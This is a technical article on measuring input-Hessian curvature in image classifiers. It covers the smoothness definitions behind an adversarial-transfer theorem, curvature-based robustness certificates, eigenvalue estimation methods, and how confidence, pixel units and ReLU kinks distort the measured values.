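The bound from $\beta$ always holds, but for the step of 0.25 it is more than five times the true loss. The largest eigenvalue within the step's length also gives a valid bound, which is much tighter for short steps.

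This suggests a repair, which is to take the supremum over an $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood of the data:

$$\bar\sigma_{F,\varepsilon} = \sup_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \max_{\|\gamma\|_2\le\varepsilon} \lambda_*(x+\gamma, y).$$

If $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, every point on the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so this number covers the whole path. This number lies between $\bar\sigma_F$ and $\beta$.

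In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues prove Theorem 1, their lower bound on the probability of transfer, without assuming this condition. They expand the loss at $x+\delta$ by Taylor's theorem and write the remainder as $\tfrac12\xi^\top H\xi$, but don't say at which input to take the Hessian $H$. In Taylor's theorem, it is taken at some unknown point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. They then bound the eigenvalues of $H$ by $\bar\sigma_F$, although Definition 1 defines $\bar\sigma_F$ as a supremum over only the data distribution.

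The step would be valid if the data distribution contained the neighbourhood of each image. But Zhang and colleagues place the distribution on a manifold of normal images, and their explanation of adversarial training relies on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off that manifold. They adapted the proof from Yang and colleagues, whose $\beta$ covers every input, so the gap comes from the new definition of smoothness. Replacing $\bar\sigma_F$ with $\bar\sigma_{F,\varepsilon}$ throughout would close the gap, because the rest of the proof uses upper smoothness only through this inequality. However, $\bar\sigma_{F,\varepsilon}$ is much harder to measure.

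### What a sample can estimate

The mean eigenvalue of a random sample converges to $\sigma_F$ as the sample grows, if $\sigma_F$ is finite. The largest eigenvalue in a sample is only a lower bound on the supremum $\bar\sigma_F$, and the sample isn't enough to determine the gap between them.

In the earlier case, the eigenvalue is 101 at one image in 100 and 1 at the rest. A random sample of 50 images has a 60% chance of containing none of the images with the larger eigenvalue, in which case the sample mean and the sample maximum are both 1. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the mean is about 0.1, so the estimate will be close to the true mean of 2. If one image in a million also had an eigenvalue of 10,000, the mean would rise by only 0.01 but the supremum would rise about a hundredfold, and a sample of 10,000 would have a 99% chance of not containing such an image.

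Markov's inequality uses the mean to bound the share of data points with large eigenvalues. Suppose a share $p$ of the data points have eigenvalues of at least $k\sigma_F$. These points contribute at least $pk\sigma_F$ to the mean $\sigma_F$, and the others contribute at least zero, so $pk\sigma_F \le \sigma_F$ and $p \le 1/k$. At most 10% of data points can have eigenvalues ten times the mean or more, and at most 1% can have eigenvalues a hundred times the mean or more. The inequality doesn't limit how large the eigenvalues in that 1% can be, and it doesn't apply to the points between an image and its perturbed version.

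Markov's inequality also requires non-negative values, which is another reason to average absolute eigenvalues. If half the signed eigenvalues were 100 and half were $-98$, the mean would be 1, yet half the points would have an eigenvalue a hundred times the mean.

CLEVER is a method for estimating a supremum from a sample. It measures the output's gradient at random points near an image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to the largest value. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* notes that the resulting estimate of the local Lipschitz constant is tighter than earlier bounds but gives no formal certificate.

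### Curvature certificates

A robustness certificate is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted label. It requires an upper bound on the curvature, and that bound has to come from the network's weights rather than from a sample of inputs.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived such a bound and built a certificate from it. Let $f(x)$ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of a wrong class, so that the decision boundary between the two is where $f(x) = 0$. Singla and Feizi look for the shortest distance from an input $x_0$ to this boundary. For any number $\eta$, they minimise

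$$\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|_2^2 + \eta f(x)$$

over all inputs $x$. On the boundary the second term is zero, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary, and each $\eta$ therefore gives a lower bound on that distance.

The minimisation is usually hard because $f$ can curve both upward and downward. But if the eigenvalues of $f$'s Hessian lie between a negative number $m$ and a positive number $M$ at every input, then for $-1/M \le \eta \le -1/m$ the first term's curvature makes the whole expression convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Choosing the best $\eta$ in this range gives the certificate. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example for that wrong class. After training networks with a penalty on the curvature bound, Singla and Feizi found such points for 44% of MNIST test inputs with two layers, 23% with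 three and 20% with four.

For two-layer networks, $m$ and $M$ come from the weights and from limits on the activation function's second derivative. For deeper networks, the calculation multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices, and the bound can grow quickly with depth. The table gives results for sigmoid networks on MNIST, with and without the penalty. Certified accuracy, computed on 150 random images, is the share of correctly classified test images with a certificate above an L2 distance of 0.5.

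| Layers | Training | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 98.37% | 54.17% | 0.485 |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 98.08% | 83.53% | 0.847 |
| 3 | Standard | 98.37% | 0.00% | 0.069 |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 97.71% | 88.33% | 1.078 |
| 4 | Standard | 98.39% | 0.00% | 0.005 |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 97.41% | 89.61% | 1.053 |

A loose curvature bound would also produce the zeros, so they don't prove that the deeper standard networks are fragile. Singla and Feizi checked how loose the bound was by comparing it with the largest eigenvalue they found on test images, which is a lower bound on the true constant. The gap widened with depth and narrowed when they trained with the penalty.

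### Certificates that use curvature near one input

A global bound covers inputs that no attacker with a small budget could reach. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a bound that needs only the curvature in a ball around the input. Let $f$ be the difference between the two scores of a two-class classifier, and let $K_R$ be the largest Hessian norm within a distance $R$ of $x$. For L2 changes, any $\delta$ that alters the label satisfies

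$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \max_{R>0}\, \min\left\{R,\; \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 + \tfrac{R}{2}K_R}\right\}.$$

Either the change leaves the ball and is therefore longer than $R$, or it stays inside, where the score difference falls at an average rate no greater than the denominator.

Mustafa and colleagues wanted to train networks with this bound, but searching the ball for the largest Hessian norm at every step would take too much computation. They therefore replaced $K_R$ with the Hessian norm at $x$, in effect the same substitution Zhang and colleagues made. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they state the assumption that the two values are roughly equal, which holds when the function is close to quadratic near $x$. Over a distance of 1.15, the curvature of the logistic loss rises 25-fold, so the loss is far from quadratic.

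Entesari and colleagues also reduce the bound, using an anchored Lipschitz constant that fixes one of the two points in the definition at the input of interest, $x$, and lets only the other vary. The function $\tanh$ has a global constant of 1, but its constant anchored at $x = 2$ is below 0.582. Anchoring the gradient's constant at $x$ is enough for a certificate, because the Taylor expansion only involves differences between the gradient at $x$ and gradients along the path.

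More recently, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, kept the Hessian at the data point and added a term for how much it can change. If the Hessian has Lipschitz constant $L_H$, then

$$f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\delta^\top H(x)\delta + \tfrac16 L_H\|\delta\|_2^3.$$

This is a second answer to the path objection. The eigenvalue at $x$ can be used in a valid bound if the cubic term accounts for any increase in curvature along the path.

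The logistic example shows how much these choices matter. The classifier's label stays correct while the loss is below 0.693, so each curvature value implies a distance within which the loss can't reach that level. The true distance to the boundary is 1.15.

| Curvature used in the bound on the loss | Value | Distance it would certify |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue at the data point | 0.158 | 2.70 (false) |
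| β | 4 | 0.57 |
| Largest eigenvalue within the certified distance | 2.28 | 0.76 |
| Anchored constant of the gradient | 2.12 | 0.78 |
| Eigenvalue at the data point plus cubic term | 0.158, with $L_H = 6.16$ | 0.83 |

Treating the data point's eigenvalue as a bound would certify more than twice the true distance of 1.15. The valid certificates computed from the loss all fall short of that distance, partly because the softmax makes the loss curved. The logistic classifier's logits are linear, so applying Mustafa and colleagues' bound to the score difference gives $K_R = 0$ and a certificate of exactly $4.6/4 = 1.15$. This is a good reason for certificates to use logits instead of the loss.

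### How practical are local bounds?

Local bounds on the gradient's Lipschitz constant are still hard to compute for large networks. For an ordinary two-layer sigmoid network, Singla and Feizi raised the mean certificate from 0.50 to 0.58 by bounding the curvature near each input instead of globally. A straightforward extension to deeper networks did not improve results significantly.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their cubic bound on a small network that controls a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Their algorithm splits the set of possible inputs into smaller regions until the bound on each is tight enough. They compared the cubic bound with a local bound that used only the gradient and its Lipschitz constant. At a tolerance of 0.01, the cubic bound cut the number of regions from about 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds.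 At 0.001, it cut the regions from 1.6 million to 435,000, but the time only from 555 to 531 seconds. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, so these results don't yet show that the method would work on the networks in transfer experiments.

Other recent work on local Lipschitz constants mostly concerns the model's output. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses information about the input region to tighten bounds on how far the output can move. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) tries to reduce the output's local Lipschitz constant and tighten its bounds, but neither method limits how fast the gradient changes.

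### Which measure suits which purpose?

Average smoothness is the practical choice for comparing ordinary trained networks, because it can be estimated from a moderate sample and one extreme image out of millions won't determine the ranking. Guaranteeing that no attack within $\varepsilon$ can change a label requires an upper bound on curvature over the $\varepsilon$-ball around each input. The global constant $\beta$ is appropriate when the inputs could be anything, or when only a global bound can be computed.

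Upper smoothness doesn't work very well for comparison or proof, because it can't be estimated reliably from a sample and it ignores the inputs that an attacker creates. A better compromise might be to find the largest eigenvalue in the $\varepsilon$-ball around each image and then average over images. Multiplied by $\varepsilon$, this average would bound the mean change in the gradient for any steps within the budget, without letting one extreme image determine the result. It would still require a search or a provable bound around every image, and the average would be too low if a search missed the roughest point.

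## How is the eigenvalue computed, and what else changes it?

For a CIFAR-10 image, with 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, the input Hessian is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries. Multiplying the Hessian by a few vectors is enough to find its dominant eigenvalue without computing every entry, and takes little more than the code that already computes gradients. The result depends on the shape of the decision boundary, but the classifier's confidence, the units of the pixels and, in a ReLU network, the step length used in the calculation can each change it by orders of magnitude.

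### Multiplying the Hessian by a vector

Double backpropagation gives the product exactly. Choose a vector $v$ and take its dot product with the input gradient. The result is a single number that depends on $x$, so it has a gradient of its own, and that gradient is the product:

$$\nabla_x\left(\nabla_x L(x)\cdot v\right) = Hv.$$

To multiply the Hessian by $v$, a program runs the network forwards and backwards to get the input gradient, recording every operation. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with $v$ and runs backwards through the record to differentiate the result. On the earlier surface $L = 3x_1 + 2x_1^2 - 3x_2^2$, the gradient is $(3+4x_1, -6x_2)$. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is $1.8 + 2.4x_1 - 4.8x_2$, and its gradient is $(2.4, -4.8)$. Multiplying $v$ directly by the Hessian, which is diagonal with entries 4 and $-6$, gives the same vector. Mustafa and colleagues,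 who use this kind of product during training, say it takes the same order of computation as ordinary backpropagation.

The alternative is a finite difference, which compares the gradients at two inputs a distance $h$ apart, for a $v$ of length 1:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hv) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) derives this formula from a Taylor expansion of the gradient. The expansion leaves out terms of order $h^2$, so the error after dividing by $h$ is roughly proportional to $h$. Making $h$ extremely small doesn't help, because the two gradients are then nearly equal and the division magnifies rounding errors.

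In the logistic example (a weight vector of length 4 and a margin of 4.6), the exact eigenvalue is 0.158. A finite difference with a step of 0.01 towards the boundary gives 0.161, and a step of 0.25 gives 0.266. A step of 0.25 away from the boundary gives 0.100, so with a long step the estimate depends on whether one uses $v$ or $-v$. Taking the gradients at a distance $h = 0.25$ on both sides of $x$ and dividing their difference by $2h$ gives 0.183 and requires one extra gradient evaluation.

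*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) uses a shortcut that drops $\nabla_x L(x)$ from the formula. The shortcut is correct only where the gradient at $x$ is zero. Elsewhere, as $h$ shrinks, its result approaches the direction of the gradient, whatever the Hessian is.

### From products to the dominant eigenvalue

Power iteration starts from a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats:

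$$v_{t+1} = \frac{Hv_t}{\|Hv_t\|_2}.$$

Each multiplication stretches every eigenvector component by its own eigenvalue, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue outgrows the rest. The number $v_t^\top H v_t$ then estimates that component's eigenvalue, including its sign. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and $-6$ and the starting vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the first four estimates are $-2.4$, $-4.0$, $-5.0$ and $-5.5$, and the estimate after ten multiplications is $-5.998$. Each step here shrinks the first component relative to the second by a factor of $4/6$. When the two largest eigenvalues are close in size, this factor is close to 1 and convergence is slow. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses power iteration to find the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for a series of networks along a path between two trained ones.

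Power iteration can fail when two eigenvalues have the same size and opposite signs. If they are 6 and $-6$, the vector can alternate between $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, while $v_t^\top H v_t$ stays at $-1.68$. The length $\|Hv_t\|_2$ is 6 from the first step, so it is the safer estimate when only the absolute value matters.

The Lanczos algorithm also uses Hessian-vector products, but it keeps all the previous vectors and finds the best estimate among their combinations. On a surface with two coordinates, two products give the exact eigenvalues, even when they are 6 and $-6$. On a large Hessian, Lanczos usually needs fewer products than power iteration for the same accuracy.

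With exact products, both methods can only underestimate the dominant eigenvalue, because the Hessian cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than that eigenvalue. Stopping too early therefore makes a model look smoother than it is.

### Cost and sample size

Building the full Hessian of one CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 Hessian-vector products, one per column, while ten steps of power iteration take ten. Mustafa and colleagues found that ten steps were enough for a reasonable approximation with a related method, gradient ascent on $\|Hv\|_2$. With finite differences, ten products need 11 gradients, because they all use the same gradient at $x$. Measuring 100 images therefore takes 1,100 gradients, about 2% of the 50,000 needed for one pass through the training images. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes.

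The saving is greater for larger images. Zhang and colleagues also used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels. Each image has 150,528 coordinates, so its Hessian would fill about 90 gigabytes in single precision. A Hessian-vector product still takes only about as much computation as a few gradients.

The notes to Zhang and colleagues' code on ecosyste.ms list the function that computes the eigenvalue, `get_hessian_eigenvalues_from_sample`, and the setting `which='LM'`, for largest magnitude. SciPy's Lanczos routine has an option with the same name, so the code probably uses Lanczos. The number of images in each average does not appear in the paper, its appendix or these notes. The paper's error bars come from three training runs with different random seeds, so they don't directly show how much the average would change with another sample of images.

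*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports averaging the same eigenvalue over 100 CIFAR-10 images. It used all 10,000 test images for gradient similarity, which needs only one gradient per model and image. Whether 100 images are enough depends on how much the eigenvalue varies between images. If the standard deviation across images were twice the mean, the standard error would be 20% of the mean, which is small enough to detect a tenfold difference between models but not a 10% difference. Using the same images for every model removes some of this noise from the comparison.

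The eigenvalue can be averaged over a single class instead of the whole dataset. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. Its bound on the loss under attack contains the largest eigenvalue averaged over the real images of one class. Computing this average for each class would reveal a model that is smooth on most classes but rough on one.

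### Cheaper substitutes

Computing ten products per image is practical for a one-off measurement but takes a lot of computation when repeated at every training step, so researchers often use simpler summaries of the Hessian.

The Frobenius norm of $H$ is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the square of this norm equals the average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random vectors $z$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. A single product $Hz$ therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the square. If one eigenvalue dominates, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1.4 times its mean. Power iteration would do better in that case, since one multiplication by $H$ aligns a random vector with the dominant eigenvector.

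The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* writes it as the average of $\upsilon^\top H \upsilon$ over random vectors $\upsilon$. Estimating the trace this way also takes one Hessian-vector product per random vector, but positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the sum.

| Nonzero eigenvalues | Largest absolute eigenvalue | Frobenius norm | Trace |
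|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 6, −6 | 6 | 8.5 | 0 |

The surface with three eigenvalues of 4 is smoother than the first surface when measured by the dominant eigenvalue, but rougher when measured by the Frobenius norm or the trace. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the dominant eigenvalue, so a small norm guarantees a small dominant eigenvalue. With 3,072 coordinates, the norm can be up to 55 times larger, so a large norm doesn't guarantee a large dominant eigenvalue. In general, neither a small nor a large trace guarantees a dominant eigenvalue of similar size.

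One can also measure the curvature along the gradient by multiplying the Hessian by the gradient scaled to length 1. This needs one Hessian-vector product and no random vectors. The result is also the gradient of $\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so it shows how the gradient's length changes as the input moves. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* uses this to steer an attack towards inputs with a high loss and a short gradient. With the finite-difference approximation, the attack needs only a weighted sum of two ordinary gradients, one at the current input and one a short step away.

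Curvature along the gradient depends heavily on how closely the gradient aligns with the most curved direction. If $H$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, $\|Hv\|_2$ for the scaled gradient $v$ is that eigenvalue times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the most curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a cosine of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. With those cosines, two networks with equal eigenvalues would differ by about a factor of two if curvature along the gradient were used as a substitute for the eigenvalue, and the fine-tuned network would look rougher.

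### Where the curvature of cross-entropy comes from

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - \mathbf{y}_k$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{y}_k)\,\nabla_x z_k.$$

Both factors in each term depend on the input, so differentiating again produces two sums. One contains the derivatives of the probabilities, $\nabla_x p_k = p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j\right)$. The other contains the second derivatives of the logits. Together they give the earlier formula for the input Hessian, written here with the Jacobian $J$, the matrix whose rows are the logits' input gradients (the transpose of $G$):

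$$H = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J + \sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{y}_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k.$$

The first term, which doesn't depend on the true label, is the covariance matrix of the logits' gradients, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. It is large when the model assigns substantial probability to several classes whose logits respond differently to changes in the input. It is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class.

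In a ReLU network, the second term is zero except at the kinks, so the Hessian equals this covariance matrix. With ten classes, at most nine of its 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero, and those are all positive. The trace is then a better substitute for the largest eigenvalue than it is in general, because it lies between one and nine times that eigenvalue. The Frobenius norm is at most three times that eigenvalue. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) finds that when the loss depends on a single logit, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and all the others are zero.

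The covariance form also allows the largest eigenvalue to be computed without iteration. Subtracting the probability-weighted mean gradient from each class's logit gradient and multiplying the result by $\sqrt{p_k}$ gives ten vectors. The ten-by-ten matrix of their dot products has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full Hessian of the ReLU network, so ten logit gradients are enough to find the largest eigenvalue exactly.

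### ReLU kinks and the size of the step

An exact value at one input can miss most of the change in a ReLU network's gradient, because the gradient can jump at the kinks. For example, a curve made of straight segments, each 0.01 long in $x$, can follow the parabola $3x^2$. Its slope rises by 0.06 at every kink, an average of 6 per unit of $x$, which matches the parabola. But its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. Automatic differentiation treats a ReLU's second derivative as zero even there, so double backpropagation would give zero curvature.

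A finite difference recovers the jumps if the step is long enough to cross them. A step of 0.1 crosses ten kinks, which change the slope by a total of 0.6, and dividing by 0.1 gives 6. With a step of 0.0001, the result is zero from 99% of starting points and 600 from the other 1%. The average over all starting points is still 6, but the average over a sample of 100 images would depend on whether any of them lay next to a kink.

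Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite step for this reason. They wanted to measure how the gradient varies over the neighbourhood an attacker can reach, because the curvature at a single point may be irrelevant to an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), which also uses the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian to measure smoothness, explicitly assumes that the Hessian's eigenvalues represent the local curvature well. For an exact Hessian of a ReLU network, this holds only if crossing kinks adds little to the change in the gradient.

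The two kinds of calculation can therefore measure different things on the same network. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a ReLU network, as their surrogate on CIFAR-10, so if their code uses double backpropagation, as most such code does, their values describe only the softmax part of the curvature. A large average would still mean that the gradient changes quickly, but a small one wouldn't rule out large jumps in the gradient nearby.

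With a longer step, the finite difference is no longer linear in $v$, so power iteration and Lanczos are no longer guaranteed to find the dominant eigenvalue. The longer step also mixes in curvature from further away. In the logistic example, a step of 0.25 raised the value from 0.158 to 0.266. When the Hessian is continuous, the finite difference is an average of $Hv$ along the step, so its length can't exceed the largest eigenvalue within a distance $h$ of the image. If $h$ equals the perturbation budget, that length is a lower bound on the neighbourhood maximum that a valid transfer theorem would need.

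A sensible choice for $h$ is the length of the perturbations being studied. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 4/255 can have an L2 length of up to 0.87, far longer than the steps that give an accurate derivative at a point. Reporting the eigenvalue at two or three step lengths would show how much it depends on $h$.

### Confidence and the scale of the logits

Doubling the logistic classifier's weights and bias, as in the previous section, doubles its logits and makes its eigenvalue much smaller without changing any predicted label. The table shows other multiples of the logits, and the distance to the boundary stays at 1.15 in every row.

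| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the right class | Length of the input gradient | Dominant eigenvalue | Eigenvalue divided by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.155 | 0.038 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.182 | 0.331 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.040 | 0.158 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 | 0.0065 | 8.0 |
| 10 | $1 - 10^{-20}$ | $4\times10^{-19}$ | $1.7\times10^{-17}$ | 40 |

At ten times the original scale, the eigenvalue falls from 0.158 to about $10^{-17}$. A program that stores the probability in double precision would round it to exactly 1 and might report an eigenvalue of zero. Measured by average smoothness, this classifier would look almost perfectly smooth, but an attacker still has to move the input as far as before.

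As the scale of the logits grows, the eigenvalue rises until the margin reaches about 2.4, then falls. Multiplying the logits by $c$ multiplies the squared length of the weight vector by $c^2$, but a larger $c$ also pushes the probability towards 1, which shrinks the factor $s(1-s)$. A model can therefore look smooth either because it is very confident or because its logits barely respond to the input.

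Dividing by the gradient's length, as Srinivas and colleagues propose, corrects for the scale of the loss but not for the scale of the logits. In the last column the ratio rises with the scale, so the most confident classifier looks roughest. (At ten times the scale, the small constant they add to the denominator would far exceed the gradient and bring the ratio close to zero.)

This effect matters beyond the example because training with cross-entropy favors large logits. Once an image is classified correctly, increasing the scale of the logits always lowers its loss. In the example, doubling the scale cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.0001. The CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues list classify at least 99.87% of the training images correctly, so most of the images in a smoothness estimate are probably in the region where a small increase in confidence makes the eigenvalue much smaller.

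However, lower confidence doesn't always mean a larger eigenvalue. Label smoothing trains a network to give the true label a probability below 1. Zhang and colleagues used target probabilities between 0.9 and 0.5, and label smoothing lowered the average eigenvalue on both of their datasets. This may be because the logits' gradients shrank enough to outweigh the effect of the extra uncertainty.

The same problem arises at kinks, where the gradient of logit $k$ jumps. The gradient of the loss jumps by $p_k - \mathbf{y}_k$ times as much, and this factor is close to zero when the model is confident and correct. A fairer comparison would first divide each model's logits by a constant, chosen so that all the models have the same average confidence on the same images. This doesn't change the decision boundaries.

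### Pixel scale and resolution

The eigenvalue also depends on the units of the input. If a program stores pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, a step of one unit changes the brightness by 1/255 as much. Every first derivative therefore falls by a factor of 255, and every second derivative by a factor of $255^2 = 65{,}025$. The logistic eigenvalue becomes $2.4\times10^{-6}$, and the distance to the boundary becomes 293.

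Some papers measure pixels from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give their attack budgets on the 0 to 255 scale, while Zhang and colleagues write theirs as fractions such as 4/255. Many programs also subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation before an image enters the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the eigenvalue computed with respect to the standardised pixels is 16 times smaller than the one computed with respect to pixels from 0 to 1.

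Resolution has a similar effect. Suppose we enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a block of 49, and the classifier averages each block back to one pixel before processing the image as usual. It makes the same decisions, but its dominant eigenvalue is 49 times smaller. A change of the same visible strength now has seven times the L2 length, because it affects 49 times as many pixels. Values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette are therefore on different scales even when both use pixels from 0 to 1.

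For these reasons, eigenvalues from different papers aren't directly comparable unless the input units, resolution and loss all match. Multiplying the eigenvalue by the squared L2 budget removes the effect of pixel units, but not the effect of confidence, as long as the eigenvalue and the budget use the same units. In the logistic example, the product is 0.0099 whether the step is expressed as 0.25 or as 63.75 on the 0-to-255 scale.

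### Does the squared gradient length bound the eigenvalue?

Computing second derivatives at every training step is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues look for a way to lower the eigenvalue using first derivatives only. They argue that a penalty on the input gradient's length will do it, because

$$\sigma(H) \;\le\; \|H\|_F \;\approx\; \left\|\nabla_x L\,(\nabla_x L)^\top\right\|_F \;\le\; \|\nabla_x L\|_2^2.$$

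The first inequality is true for any Hessian, and the last is an equality. The middle step is weaker because it approximates the Hessian by the outer product of the gradient with itself.

A related statement is exact. Let $L(x,k)$ be the loss if the label were $k$, and average the outer product over labels drawn from the model's own prediction:

$$\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x L(x,k)\,\nabla_x L(x,k)^\top = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J.$$

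This is the first term of the cross-entropy Hessian. But Zhang and colleagues use only the true label in their argument, and a good classifier's gradient for that label is unusually small.

In the logistic example, the squared gradient length is 0.0016 for the true label and 15.7 for the wrong one. The exact eigenvalue is the average of the two weighted by the model's label probabilities, which is 0.158. The wrong label has a probability of only about 0.01 but contributes 99% of the eigenvalue, and the approximation leaves it out. The eigenvalue is therefore about 99 times the true label's squared gradient length, which was supposed to be an upper bound. In general the ratio is $s/(1-s)$, or $e^m$ for a margin of $m$, so the approximation is exact on the decision boundary and gets exponentially worse as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. The bound fails at every correctly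 classified input, which includes almost all of the training images.

The argument also conflicts with the same paper's account of adversarial training, which assumes that each training input is a local minimum of the loss. The gradient is zero there, so the chain of inequalities would imply that the curvature is zero too, and adversarial training would have no curvature to reduce.

A model can have a longer gradient than another and still have a lower eigenvalue. A second logistic classifier, with a weight vector of length 1 and a margin of 3, has a longer gradient than the first (0.047 against 0.040) but a lower eigenvalue (0.045). The low-curvature network that Srinivas and colleagues trained also had a longer gradient than the standard network but a much smaller Hessian norm.

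A penalty on the Jacobian has a firmer basis. Zhang and colleagues justify it by showing that the input gradient vanishes when the Jacobian does, and then rely on the same chain. For a ReLU network, there is a more direct argument away from the kinks. No eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ can exceed $\tfrac12$, so

$$\sigma(H) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

This holds at any level of confidence. It ignores the small factor that comes from the probabilities, so it is usually loose for a confident model, but scaling up the logits isn't enough to satisfy it. Although the gradient-length argument fails, the gradient penalty may still work in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured lower eigenvalues in networks trained with either penalty. Some of that reduction could come from changes in confidence, which the eigenvalue alone can't distinguish from a change in the shape of the loss.

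## Does lower input curvature make a classifier more robust?

If the gradient and the loss at an image stay the same, lower input curvature makes the classifier harder to fool there. Training methods rarely hold both fixed, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain in robustness comes from lower curvature. Networks trained with a direct penalty on curvature reach most of the robustness of adversarially trained ones, which is good evidence that curvature matters. But the least curved networks aren't always the most robust.

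### Bounds on the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds on the size of the smallest perturbation that fools a two-class classifier. The classifier is right as long as the loss stays below a threshold $t$, which for cross-entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Let the loss gap $c = t - L(x)$ be how much an attacker has to raise the loss. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest signed eigenvalue of the input Hessian (which they assume isn't negative), and $u$ the corresponding unit eigenvector.

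They replace the loss near $x$ with its quadratic approximation. If $r^*$ is the shortest perturbation that raises this approximate loss by $c$, then

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right) \;\le\; \|r^*\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{|g\cdot u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g\cdot u)^2}}-1\right).$$

For the lower bound, let $\alpha$ be the length of $r^*$. A step of this length can raise the loss by at most $\|g\|_2\,\alpha$ through the gradient and at most $\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$ through the Hessian. The two together must reach $c$, so $\|g\|_2\,\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2 \ge c$. Solving this for $\alpha$ gives the left-hand side.

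The length of any perturbation that fools the classifier is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a step along $u$ or $-u$, whichever doesn't go against the gradient. A step of length $\alpha$ raises the loss by $|g\cdot u|\,\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$. Setting this increase equal to $c$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives the right-hand side. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along $u$.

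The table shows the bounds for a gradient of length 1, a loss gap of 1 and a cosine of 0.5 between the gradient and $u$.

| Curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound on the distance | Upper bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

At high curvature the distance is roughly $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, so doubling it requires cutting the curvature to a quarter. Reducing the curvature increases the distance less when the curvature is already low. If no eigenvalue is negative, a step along the gradient raises the loss by at least $\|g\|_2$ per unit of length, so a step of $c/\|g\|_2 = 1$ always fools the approximate classifier. At a curvature of 1 the distance is at least 0.73, so removing the rest of the curvature could increase it by at most 37%.

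The comparison so far holds for a fixed gradient length and loss gap. Suppose a second classifier has a curvature of 1 instead of 10, but its gradient is ten times as long. The upper bound for the second classifier is 0.20, while the lower bound for the first is 0.36. The second classifier is therefore easier to fool, although its curvature is lower.

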